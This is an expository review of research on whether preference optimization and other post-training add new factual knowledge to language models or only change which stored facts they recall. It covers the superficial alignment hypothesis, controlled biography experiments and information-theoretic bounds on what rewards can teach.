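# Can preference optimization teach a language model new facts, or only reshape what it already does?

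## Storing, recalling and stating a fact: the background

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements about answers. A person or a program marks one answer to a prompt as better than another, and training then makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Developers apply it late, to a model that has already learned to predict text from trillions of words, and it did much to turn text predictors into assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. Quiz scores alone can't establish whether it also teaches a model new facts, because a model that answers more questions correctly after the training may have gained facts or may have become better at producing facts it had already learned.

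### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Training adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. When the model answers a question without looking anything up, the answer has to come from these weights.

Most of the information in a model's weights comes from pretraining. Pretraining uses web pages, papers and code, and at each position in the text it raises the probability of the token that actually follows. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family whose training data are all public. Those models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering material, a stage called "midtraining", and then on another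 50 or 100 billion tokens to adapt them to long documents. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing a document but unreliable at following a request.

Everything after that is post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model trains on pairs of a prompt and a response, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting which texts a model saw in training, describes the loss as next-token prediction, just as in pretraining. The responses may be written by people or by other models, as with much of the data for Olmo 3. In both cases the model learns to imitate a complete text it did not write, so it can learn a fact from that text in the same way as from a web page.

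Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works differently. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline. Annotators rank answers that the model has produced, and developers train a second network, the reward model, on those rankings. The language model then writes new answers, and training reinforces the ones that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. In that final step, the language model trains only on tokens it generated itself, and the outside input is a score.

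Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, without a reward model. The model need not have written either answer. Researchers call training on-policy when the current model has just produced the answers, and off-policy when they come from an earlier version or another source. The difference matters a good deal for facts, because an off-policy answer may contain a date that never appeared in the model's earlier training data.

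Many recent pipelines end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule, such as checking that the final number in a mathematical solution is right. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples a group of answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's mean. Here too, the model writes all the text itself and receives only a score for each answer.

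In practice the stages overlap. Olmo 3's midtraining data already include instructions and worked reasoning, so the base model was trained on questions with answers before post-training starts. Scores on factual tests also rise and fall from stage to stage. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored 33.1% after SFT, 37.0% after DPO and 31.9% after reinforcement learning. Repeat runs of that test typically vary by about 0.2 points, so sampling noise does not explain these changes. Accuracy alone does not show whether the model gained and lost facts or whether the same facts became easier and then harder for it to produce, though it would be strange if DPO had added a batch of facts and reinforcement learning had deleted them a few days later.

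### One fact and three ways of having it

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Each triple covers all the wordings of the question and of the correct answer, so the fact is separate from any one sentence that expresses it. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes knowledge from memorization. A model that can only reproduce the string "Paris is the capital of France" has memorized a sentence without knowing the fact.

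Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented a person called Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996, for a controlled experiment in *Physics of Language Models*. "The model knows Anya's birth date" can mean three things. The fact may be stored, meaning that the weights encode it, whether or not anyone can get the model to produce it. It may be accessible, meaning that the model produces the date with useful probability when asked. Or it may be stated, meaning that it appears in the answer a user reads.

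Suppose no training document mentions Anya. The model has not stored her birth date, but it has learned what birth dates look like and how to answer questions about them, so it gives a plausible date that is almost certainly false. Researchers call this a hallucination. Now suppose one document did mention her, and the model correctly completes "Anya Briar Forger was born on" but gives a wrong date in reply to "When is Anya Briar Forger's birthday?" The model has stored the fact but fails to recall it when asked the question. Or suppose the model would give the right date nine times in ten, but its post-training rewarded it for declining questions about private people. It then refuses to answer, although it has stored the date and can recall it. A model can also state the right date without having stored it, because the user pasted Anya's biography into the prompt or because the model made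 a lucky guess.

The safest reading of "stored" is only that the weights hold the information in some form. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact under different tasks, so there may be no single place in the network that holds Anya's birthday.

### How to tell whether a model has a fact

The usual test is closed-book question answering with greedy decoding. The model gets a question without any documents and outputs the most probable token at each step, and a grader compares its answer with the reference. A correct answer about something hard to guess is good evidence on all three levels. A wrong answer is far less informative, because the fact may be missing, the wording may be unlucky, or the decoding may be at fault. Gekhman and colleagues point out that taking the most probable token at each step can produce a wrong answer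 even when the model gives a correct answer a higher overall probability.

Pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, is a more lenient test than accuracy on a single answer. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 hard questions, Gekhman and colleagues measured 21.2% accuracy with greedy decoding and a pass@1,000 of 44.3%. Some of that gain is luck, which helps more when a question has fewer possible answers. Allen-Zhu and Li drew birth cities from a list of 200 and birth dates from 67,200 possibilities. A model guessing at random would hit the right city within 1,000 tries more than 99% of the time, and the right date about 1.5% of the time. A high pass@1,000 is therefore strong evidence that a model knows the dates, but very little evidence that it knows the cities.

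A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict something from a network's hidden states (the activations inside it as it processes text) rather than from its output. If a probe can identify Anya's birth month from the activations on her name alone, and the researchers kept Anya out of the probe's training data, the information must be in the network's weights. Probes have identified correct answers that the model never produced in 1,000 samples. But probe results are easy to overinterpret. A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting the model's uncertainty, and a model can recognize that a date is wrong without knowing the right one. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers. A failed probe shows even less, because a linear classifier can miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly.

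The test closest to the definition of a fact is to change the wording. For each invented person, Zucchet and colleagues kept some sentence templates out of training, then checked whether the model could fill in the right details in those templates. They compared its accuracy with that of the best possible guesses based only on the overall frequency of each birthplace or employer. Any accuracy above that baseline must come from information about individuals.

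*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to 13 existing models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model usually supplies it after reading the source article up to the missing word, and as known only if the model usually gets each of four questions right, two of which run backwards from object to subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they answered without reasoning first. This test is strict, because a model fails if it can name the club where Oasis first played but not the band that first played there. But even on forward questions, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded.

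When the models built for reasoning could reason before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall, compared with 5 to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps models recall simple facts that they practically cannot recall otherwise, even though a question like "When was Anya born?" requires no reasoning steps.

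A model that fails to state a fact, then, may still have stored it. To show that the fact is missing, researchers need either to control the training data so that it excludes the fact, or to find that the model fails several different kinds of test. A model that can state a fact may also struggle to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.2, found that models that retrieve an attribute well still struggle to classify or compare it, for instance to tell whether a number they can recite is odd or even.

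### The biographies experiment

When a model trained on the internet answers a question about someone correctly, nobody can be sure whether it learned the answer from a biography or from a nearly identical question in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by inventing all the data. They generated 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and wrote each person a six-sentence biography, with about 50 templates for each sentence. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies alone. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the same questions about the other half. Before the test, the models had seen every biography and practised every type of question.

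With one biography per person, the models reproduced the biographies almost perfectly, with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each attribute. On questions about the held-out people, they averaged 9.7%, with most attributes near zero. Accuracy stayed low even with a model more than five times as large, 1,350 passes over the data and a wide range of fine-tuning settings. The partial exception was the birth date, at 33%, which was also the only attribute that always came right after the person's name.

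Varying the pretraining text solved the problem. When each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy on the held-out questions rose to 96.6%. Rewording alone brought it to 41%, and five shufflings of the same six sentences brought it to 70%. Probes showed that variety led the model to link the attributes to the person's name. After training on single biographies, a probe could predict Anya's employer only at the word just before it, and reached about 2% accuracy at earlier points in the text. The model had tied the employer to the sequence of details before it, but a question supplies only the name. After training on varied biographies, a probe could predict nearly all six attributes right after the name.

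How a model stores a fact also depends on what else it is learning at the time. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 other people with varied biographies, whom they call celebrities, accuracy rose from 4.4% to 86.8% for the people who still had only one biography. Mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for later, gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half without any rewording of the biographies.

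Fine-tuning can make a memorized fact accessible if the model has already tied it to the right name, so Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that fine-tuning is often too late to repair access is too strong as a general rule. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had pretrained models memorize invented facts, each written as a subject, a meaningless token and an object. They then fine-tuned the models for one pass on half of the facts in a single ordinary wording. In their main model, accuracy across wordings absent from training rose from 36% to 76%, and the gain carried over to German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Their results probably differ from Allen-Zhu and Li's because their training lines put the object directly after the subject, much as the single biographies did with the birth date, and because their models could already handle ordinary language.

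Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separate the two kinds of learning most clearly. They first trained two copies of a small model on the same invented countries and capitals, written only as plain statements for the first copy and in five forms, including questions and dialogue, for the second. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from identical plain statements and could complete those statements almost without error. Given the prompt "- Capital of X:", which was in neither copy's training data, the first copy produced the new capitals 0% of the time and the second 97.7%. For birth years, in a run that mixed five relations, the figures were 34% and 98%. Even a copy whose earlier training paired every country with the wrong capital reached 64%.

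These were small models and rigid templates. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of rephrasing a question in their 13 larger models, presumably because those models had been trained on questions in every form. But post-training consists largely of training on requests and replies, and Jang and colleagues show that such training can make stored facts accessible even when the training examples never mention them. A rise in correct answers after preference optimization therefore doesn't prove that the model has stored any new facts. A more exact question is whether preference optimization can change what a model stores, what it can recall or what it states, and what the training data must contain for each change.

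## The hypothesis that alignment training is superficial

One influential answer is that post-training hardly changes what a model knows. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. They used "alignment" to mean the training that turns a base model into an assistant, so the hypothesis covers preference optimization as well as SFT. They also drew a testable corollary that if alignment mostly teaches style, a small set of examples should be enough.

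### A thousand examples

The experiment fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in total. Of the 1,000 examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange forums, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit community for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200. They wanted the prompts to vary and the responses to share the style of a helpful assistant. They trained the model only with SFT, without a reward model or preference pairs.

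Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's response or saw no difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. In a side experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, using sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the quality of responses, as rated by ChatGPT, but filtering the examples for quality did.

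The most persuasive result is that adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training data made the model much better at conversation. The original data contained no conversations, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. With the added dialogues, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model how conversation works, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

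None of this evidence measures factual knowledge. Crowd workers may prefer one response to another without checking the facts in either, and the researchers did not compare LIMA's factual knowledge with that of its base model.

### Comparing two models token by token

For more direct evidence, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had an aligned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, answer 1,000 requests with greedy decoding. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the aligned model's next token. That token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models, in which the aligned model had gone through SFT only, gave similar results.

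The tokens that changed were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "cannot". The two models mostly agreed on words that carried information, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs. The differences were largest in the first few tokens of an answer and shrank after that, which suggested that a base model needs little more than the right opening to answer like the tuned model.

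Lin and colleagues therefore tried to supply the opening without any training. Their method, URIAL, places a fixed 1,011-token prompt before every request, containing general instructions and three example answers in an assistant's style. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The prompted Mistral-7B base model averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral's instruct model. The prompted Llama-2-70B base model was also slightly ahead, at 4.74 against 4.67, but the prompted Llama-2-7B base model was behind, at 4.33 against 4.47. The ratings for factual accuracy followed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.1 to 0.2 points. In one case the prompted Mistral base model correctly reported that Facebook had renamed itself Meta, while the instruct model denied that the company had changed its name.

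Prompting did less well in later tests. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tried URIAL on more base models with MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. On the first turn, the prompted models came close to the official instruct models but matched them only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On the second turn, the prompted models were much worse.

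The token comparison can also miss newly learned facts. If post-training had taught the model a birth date that appears once in a 200-word answer, the base model's predictions would differ at only a token or two, and the share of unchanged positions would barely change. The base model is also given the preceding part of the aligned model's answer at each position, so after the first piece of an unfamiliar name, the rest may be easy to predict.

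*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) made a similar comparison for models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and found that a few changed tokens can greatly affect accuracy. The next-token probabilities had hardly changed at more than 83% of positions under one training recipe and more than 98% under another. Yet when the team let the base model write a solution but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices, the base model recovered the gains in accuracy. A similarly small number of reverse replacements in the trained model's solutions eliminated the gains. At the positions that changed, training had mostly moved probability among tokens that the base model already considered likely. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions.

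LIMA and URIAL date from an earlier period of post-training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put the post-training data of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, 60,000 times as much as LIMA used. Even if a thousand examples can turn a base model into a passable assistant, 45 billion tokens could still add something more.

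### Four claims under one name

The term "superficial alignment" refers to four different claims: that alignment needs little data, that it needs to change few parameters, that a prompt can replace it, and that it adds no knowledge. Only the last claim is directly about facts, and it can be false even if the other three are true.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with only 13 trainable parameters (26 bytes). Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make the task easier, but the result is still hard to explain unless the model could already do most of the arithmetic.

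Twenty-six bytes could hold only about a dozen of the birth dates in the biographies experiment, since each date was one of 67,200 possibilities and takes about 16 bits to specify. But most methods that count as changing "few" parameters change millions, which can be a tiny share of the network and still hold many facts. Allen-Zhu and Li later found that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a million added parameters could store roughly 125,000 birth dates, or somewhat fewer if the model also has to tell the people apart.

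A small training set can still teach new facts, since a thousand examples can state a thousand facts that the model has never seen. The size of the set only limits how much knowledge training adds. A prompt can also contain a new fact. When a base model with a prompt answers as well as an instruct model, it evidently had the facts those answers required, but the instruct model may know others that the questions didn't cover.

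The results on data, parameters and prompts show what would be enough to produce some behaviour, but not whether a particular training run stored new facts. Needing a lot of training doesn't show that a model learned new facts either, because it might need a million practice problems to become good at long calculations without learning a single new fact from them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making accessible behaviour more likely from extending the range of behaviour a model can reach, and notes that this distinction does not match the one between SFT and reinforcement learning. Good demonstrations can teach behaviour that the model would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the reference model may only amplify existing behaviour.

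### More data, and news from after the cutoff

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged the claims about both data and knowledge. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law. Formatting mistakes nearly disappeared after 100 examples, much as Zhou and colleagues would have expected, but reasoning mistakes continued to fall.

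They also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. They then used GPT-4o to compare the two copies' responses, with the same instructions Zhou and colleagues had used for their automatic judge. GPT-4o chose the LIMA copy in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy in 0.24%. A judge that so strongly favors the model with fewer right answers is mostly rewarding presentation, so LIMA's own preference results look like much weaker evidence about capabilities.

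Better scores on word problems are weak evidence about whether a model has learned new facts, so a separate experiment is more useful here. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the end of Llama-3-8B's pretraining data, and wrote two questions about each. The first was about the fact itself, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The second required a further step, such as naming that artist's father (Billy Ray Cyrus). They tested the base model and a copy they had fine-tuned on 2,700 questions, some requiring several steps and none containing news from after the cutoff. They avoided Meta's own instruct model because its training had made it refuse questions about recent events, and attempts to undo this damaged its other behaviour.

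| How the model met the news | Base model, direct question | Base model, two-step question | Fine-tuned copy, direct question | Fine-tuned copy, two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| SFT on the direct questions, with event and answer | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| Continued pretraining on the events | 35% | 16% | 34% | 39% |
| Event placed in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

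In the top row, training the model to answer questions raised its accuracy on the direct questions from 8% to 32%, although this training supplied none of the facts. Some answers must have been guessable, or some of the events must have been in the pretraining data after all.

The 81% after SFT may reflect memorized replies, because the direct questions in the test were also the prompts in the training data. The two-step questions are a fairer test because they did not appear in training and require the model to combine the new fact with an older one. The fine-tuned copy improved from 27% to 55% on these questions, which is too large a rise to attribute to chance even with 100 questions. SFT can therefore store new facts in a form that the model can use at least some of the time.

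Raghavendra and colleagues restate the hypothesis to say that a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining, and their results refute that version. Zhou and colleagues had written "almost entirely", and a hundred news items are only weak evidence against that claim. The experiment also used only SFT, where the training text states each fact, and the researchers left RLHF to future work.

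### What fits in the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model's output layer is a matrix that converts the final hidden state into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze the base model's other layers and trained only an addition to this matrix, so that the base model's next-token probabilities would match the aligned model's on the same text. They call any part of alignment that this addition can reproduce superficial, because the addition affects which token the model selects but not how it processes the earlier text.

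The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and the share of answers that were both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | GSM8K: base | GSM8K: new output layer | GSM8K: aligned | TruthfulQA: base | TruthfulQA: new output layer | TruthfulQA: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
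| Mistral-7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 33% | 64% | 75% |
| Qwen, 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 40% | 65% | 74% |

For the Llama models, the new output layer also reproduced all of the gain on tests of toxic and harmful responses. In mathematics it recovered between a quarter and three fifths of the gain. In one wrong answer, the modified base model worked out the total price of some pastries using the same steps as the aligned model, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

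On TruthfulQA, the output layer recovered at least two thirds of the gain. This suggests that the base model's hidden states already contained much of what it needed to prefer true answers, even though it selected false ones. But Chen and colleagues trained the layer partly on 717 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on 100 others, so it may have learned a general habit, such as contradicting the premise of a question. The output layer is also large enough to store facts, with about 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B.

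The part that the output layer does not reproduce, between 2 and 16 points on TruthfulQA, is just as ambiguous. It could consist of facts that the aligned model learned in post-training, or equally of facts that the base model had already stored but can recall only after changes to its deeper layers. Chen and colleagues attribute this part to reasoning and the use of context, which fits their mathematics examples better than it fits TruthfulQA.

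### Superficiality in bits

These disputes are hard to settle partly because Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace both terms with the length of a computer program, an idea from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it.

They begin with a task T, which consists of a set of inputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring outputs. For word problems, the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a performance level δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches that level:

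C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The program has to contain everything it uses. To solve 90% of word problems it would need a good deal of English and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Next, the program gets free access to the weights θ of a pretrained model:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, using θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task at that level of performance. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many useful tasks need a long program without the model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for "short" and instead plot the best performance they can find at each length.

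Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. The team wrote Python scripts and counted the bits in each script and its data, excluding standard software libraries. Some scripts contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering, and some contained the weights of an adapter, a small set of added parameters. Evidence about prompts, data and parameters had seemed to be about three different things, but it could now be compared in bits. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among the mid-length ones, and adapters among the longest.

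The programs were very short. The three pretrained models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and most of those bits were the script itself. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs brought little further improvement. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

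This also resolves part of the disagreement with Raghavendra and colleagues. A short program can achieve most of the possible improvement, but the last few points require far more information, so a model can be easy to adapt at one level of δ and hard to adapt at a higher one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results give less support to Chen and colleagues' output-layer approach, which produced programs that were longer and less accurate than the alternatives.

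They then compared models before and after post-training. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. For the post-trained version, going beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. They interpret the drop as a measure of how post-training brings out what the model learned in pretraining. That may be right, but the same drop would appear if post-training had put new information into the weights, because the program would no longer need to supply it. The post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

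### The price of a missing fact

Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test factual recall, but their definition also applies to facts that are absent from pretraining. Suppose someone invents 1,000 people after a model's pretraining is over and draws a birth date for each at random from the 67,200 possibilities, and the task is to give every date correctly. The model can interpret the question and write a date in the usual format, but the program has to contain the dates themselves.

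A counting argument shows roughly how long a program must be to produce a random list of dates for 1,000 people. There are 67,200 to the power of 1,000 possible lists, or about 2 to the power of 16,036. Fewer than 2 to the power of 16,016 programs are shorter than 16,016 bits, and each can produce only one list. The chance that a program can produce a random list and save more than 20 bits is therefore less than one in a million. A better pretrained model doesn't change this, because its weights can't depend on dates drawn after pretraining. Each new date takes about 16 bits, so the dates for 10,000 people take ten times as many bits as those for 1,000.

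By contrast, if the model can already recall the birth dates of 1,000 people, a short prompt is enough to make it answer questions about them, and the same prompt works for 10,000. Stored facts that are hard to reach may require some training, but the experiment by Wu, Das and colleagues suggests that the program that teaches the model to reach them need not grow with every additional fact. How the program's size grows with the number of facts is therefore a better sign of new storage than its total size. Even a program of 151 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with terabytes of pretraining data, has room for about 75,000 random birth dates.

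Real facts often take fewer bits to learn than random ones, because a model can narrow down the answer. If it has already ruled out all but two candidates in an election, it needs only one bit to learn which of them won. This matters for preference optimization, where much of the new information may arrive as scores or comparisons instead of sentences.

### What the hypothesis predicts about facts

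Zhou and colleagues' use of "knowledge" covers both storing a fact and being able to recall it. The biographies experiments and their follow-ups already show that later training can change recall, so the narrower hypothesis worth testing is that preference optimization changes which stored facts a model recalls and states but adds almost no new ones.

If alignment training is superficial, preference training should leave a model at chance on facts that are hard to guess and absent from pretraining, even if it improves on other questions. Any gains on a factual quiz should come mainly from questions that the base model could already answer in a few of many attempts, or whose answers a probe can find in its hidden states. The network should store the same facts in much the same places before and after post-training. When a post-trained model no longer gives an answer that the base model gave,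 a prompt or a little training on other questions should often restore that answer.

The prediction is less definite when the preferred answer states a new fact, as it may when another model or a person wrote it. The words "almost entirely" allow for some learning from such text, and the program-length argument requires only that the information come from somewhere. The clearest evidence against the narrower hypothesis would be a model that, after preference training, gives the correct birth dates of many invented people when asked in wording not used in training. It would then matter whether the dates had appeared in the preferred answers or the model had inferred them from scores alone, which usually carry far less information.

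## What a reward can and cannot tell a model

Whether scores alone can add a new fact to a model's weights depends on which answers the training objective favours and whether the model ever produces those answers for scoring.

### The objective and its solution

Fix one prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to an answer y, let q(y) be its probability under the model in training, and let r(y) be the reward for that answer. RLHF looks for the q that maximizes

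J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average reward of q's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, p. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over q's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as q favours answers that are unlikely under p. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

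The best possible q has a simple form:

q_opt(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Rewriting the objective in terms of q_opt turns it into J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q_opt). The first term does not depend on q, and the penalty in the second disappears only when q equals q_opt.

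The ideal outcome of RLHF is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Two answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities. An answer with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, also shows. This rules out very little, because a language model's output layer gives every token, and therefore every birth date, some positive probability.

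The objective also limits how far the model moves. Staying at the reference model incurs no penalty, so the optimum must do at least as well as staying put:

E_opt[r] − β KL(q_opt ‖ p) ≥ E_p[r]

Rearranging gives KL(q_opt ‖ p) ≤ (E_opt[r] − E_p[r]) / β, so the divergence at the optimum is at most the gain in expected reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, it cannot exceed 10 nats (about 14.4 bits).

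This is only a weak guarantee that training leaves most facts alone, because KL is an average and can stay small even if the model completely changes its answers on a few facts. Raising the probability of a single date from one in a million to near certainty adds about 13.8 nats of KL on that question. Developers average the penalty over all their prompts, and they often adjust β to keep that average near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes. Spread over 10,000 prompts, 13.8 nats comes to 0.0014 nats per prompt, which would be too small to notice in a training log.

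### A one-in-a-million answer

Suppose the reference model gives Anya's true birth date a probability of one in a million. That is lower than the 1 in 67,200 chance of picking it at random from the possible dates, so the model evidently hasn't learned it. The reward is 1 for the true date and 0 for everything else.

The solution multiplies the odds of the correct answer by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the correct date has a final probability of about 2%. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million and the probability is 99.8%. In theory, then, the objective can teach the model a fact it lacks.

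In practice, training estimates the objective from sampled answers. The chance that eight samples include the correct date is 0.000008, so the first success would take about 125,000 groups of eight on average. GRPO scales the update for each answer by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, often divided by the group's standard deviation. Until a correct date is sampled, all eight answers in each group score 0, so every advantage is 0 and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Training therefore doesn't reach the optimum, even though it exists.

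*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) reports a case of this on a word-categorization task. When only exact matches earned a reward, the average reward stayed essentially at zero for 100,000 episodes. A graded reward based on text embeddings gave the model something to learn from, and the average rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The two rewards use different scales, so these averages don't show how many exact matches the second model achieved.

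One in a million is an extreme case. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 55% chance of appearing at least once in 100 visits to the question with eight samples each. Training on other questions can also raise the probability of an answer that the model hasn't yet sampled, because the model uses the same weights for every question. Before reinforcement learning, the models in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) could usually produce, within 256 attempts, the facts that training later made reliable, so most of those facts must have started with a probability far above one in a million.

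### Counting the bits

Even when the model samples correct answers, the scores contain little information. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines, makes this argument for policy-gradient methods such as GRPO. The update from one answer is the direction in weight space that would make that answer more likely, multiplied by the advantage. The direction depends only on the model and its answer. The reward affects the update only through the advantage, so the update can't contain more information about the reward than the advantage does. If the reward is simply right or wrong, that is at most about one bit per answer, however long the answer is.

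*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that, for most of training, each token of pretraining text supplies about 3 bits of information. By contrast, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single bit from the reward.

Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each, which supplies at most one bit per sample, or about 320,000 bits in total. That would be enough for 20,000 random birth dates, so this limit alone doesn't rule out learning new facts. But a run only comes near the limit when the model is right about half the time. According to the blog post *bits per sample*, if the model's probability of a correct answer is p, reading the correct answer supplies −log₂ p bits, whereas a right-or-wrong score supplies at most −p log₂ p − (1 − p)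 log₂(1 − p) bits on average. The table applies these formulas to four cases and adds the two quantities from the worked example.

| Initial chance of the correct answer | Bits from reading it | Most bits from one score | Chance that eight samples include it | Probability at the optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the winner of a two-way election) | 1 | 1 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 365 (a day of the year) | 8.5 | 0.027 | 2.2% | 98.4% |
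| 1 in 67,200 (a full birth date) | 16.0 | 0.00026 | 0.012% | 24.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 0.00002 | 0.0008% | 2.2% |

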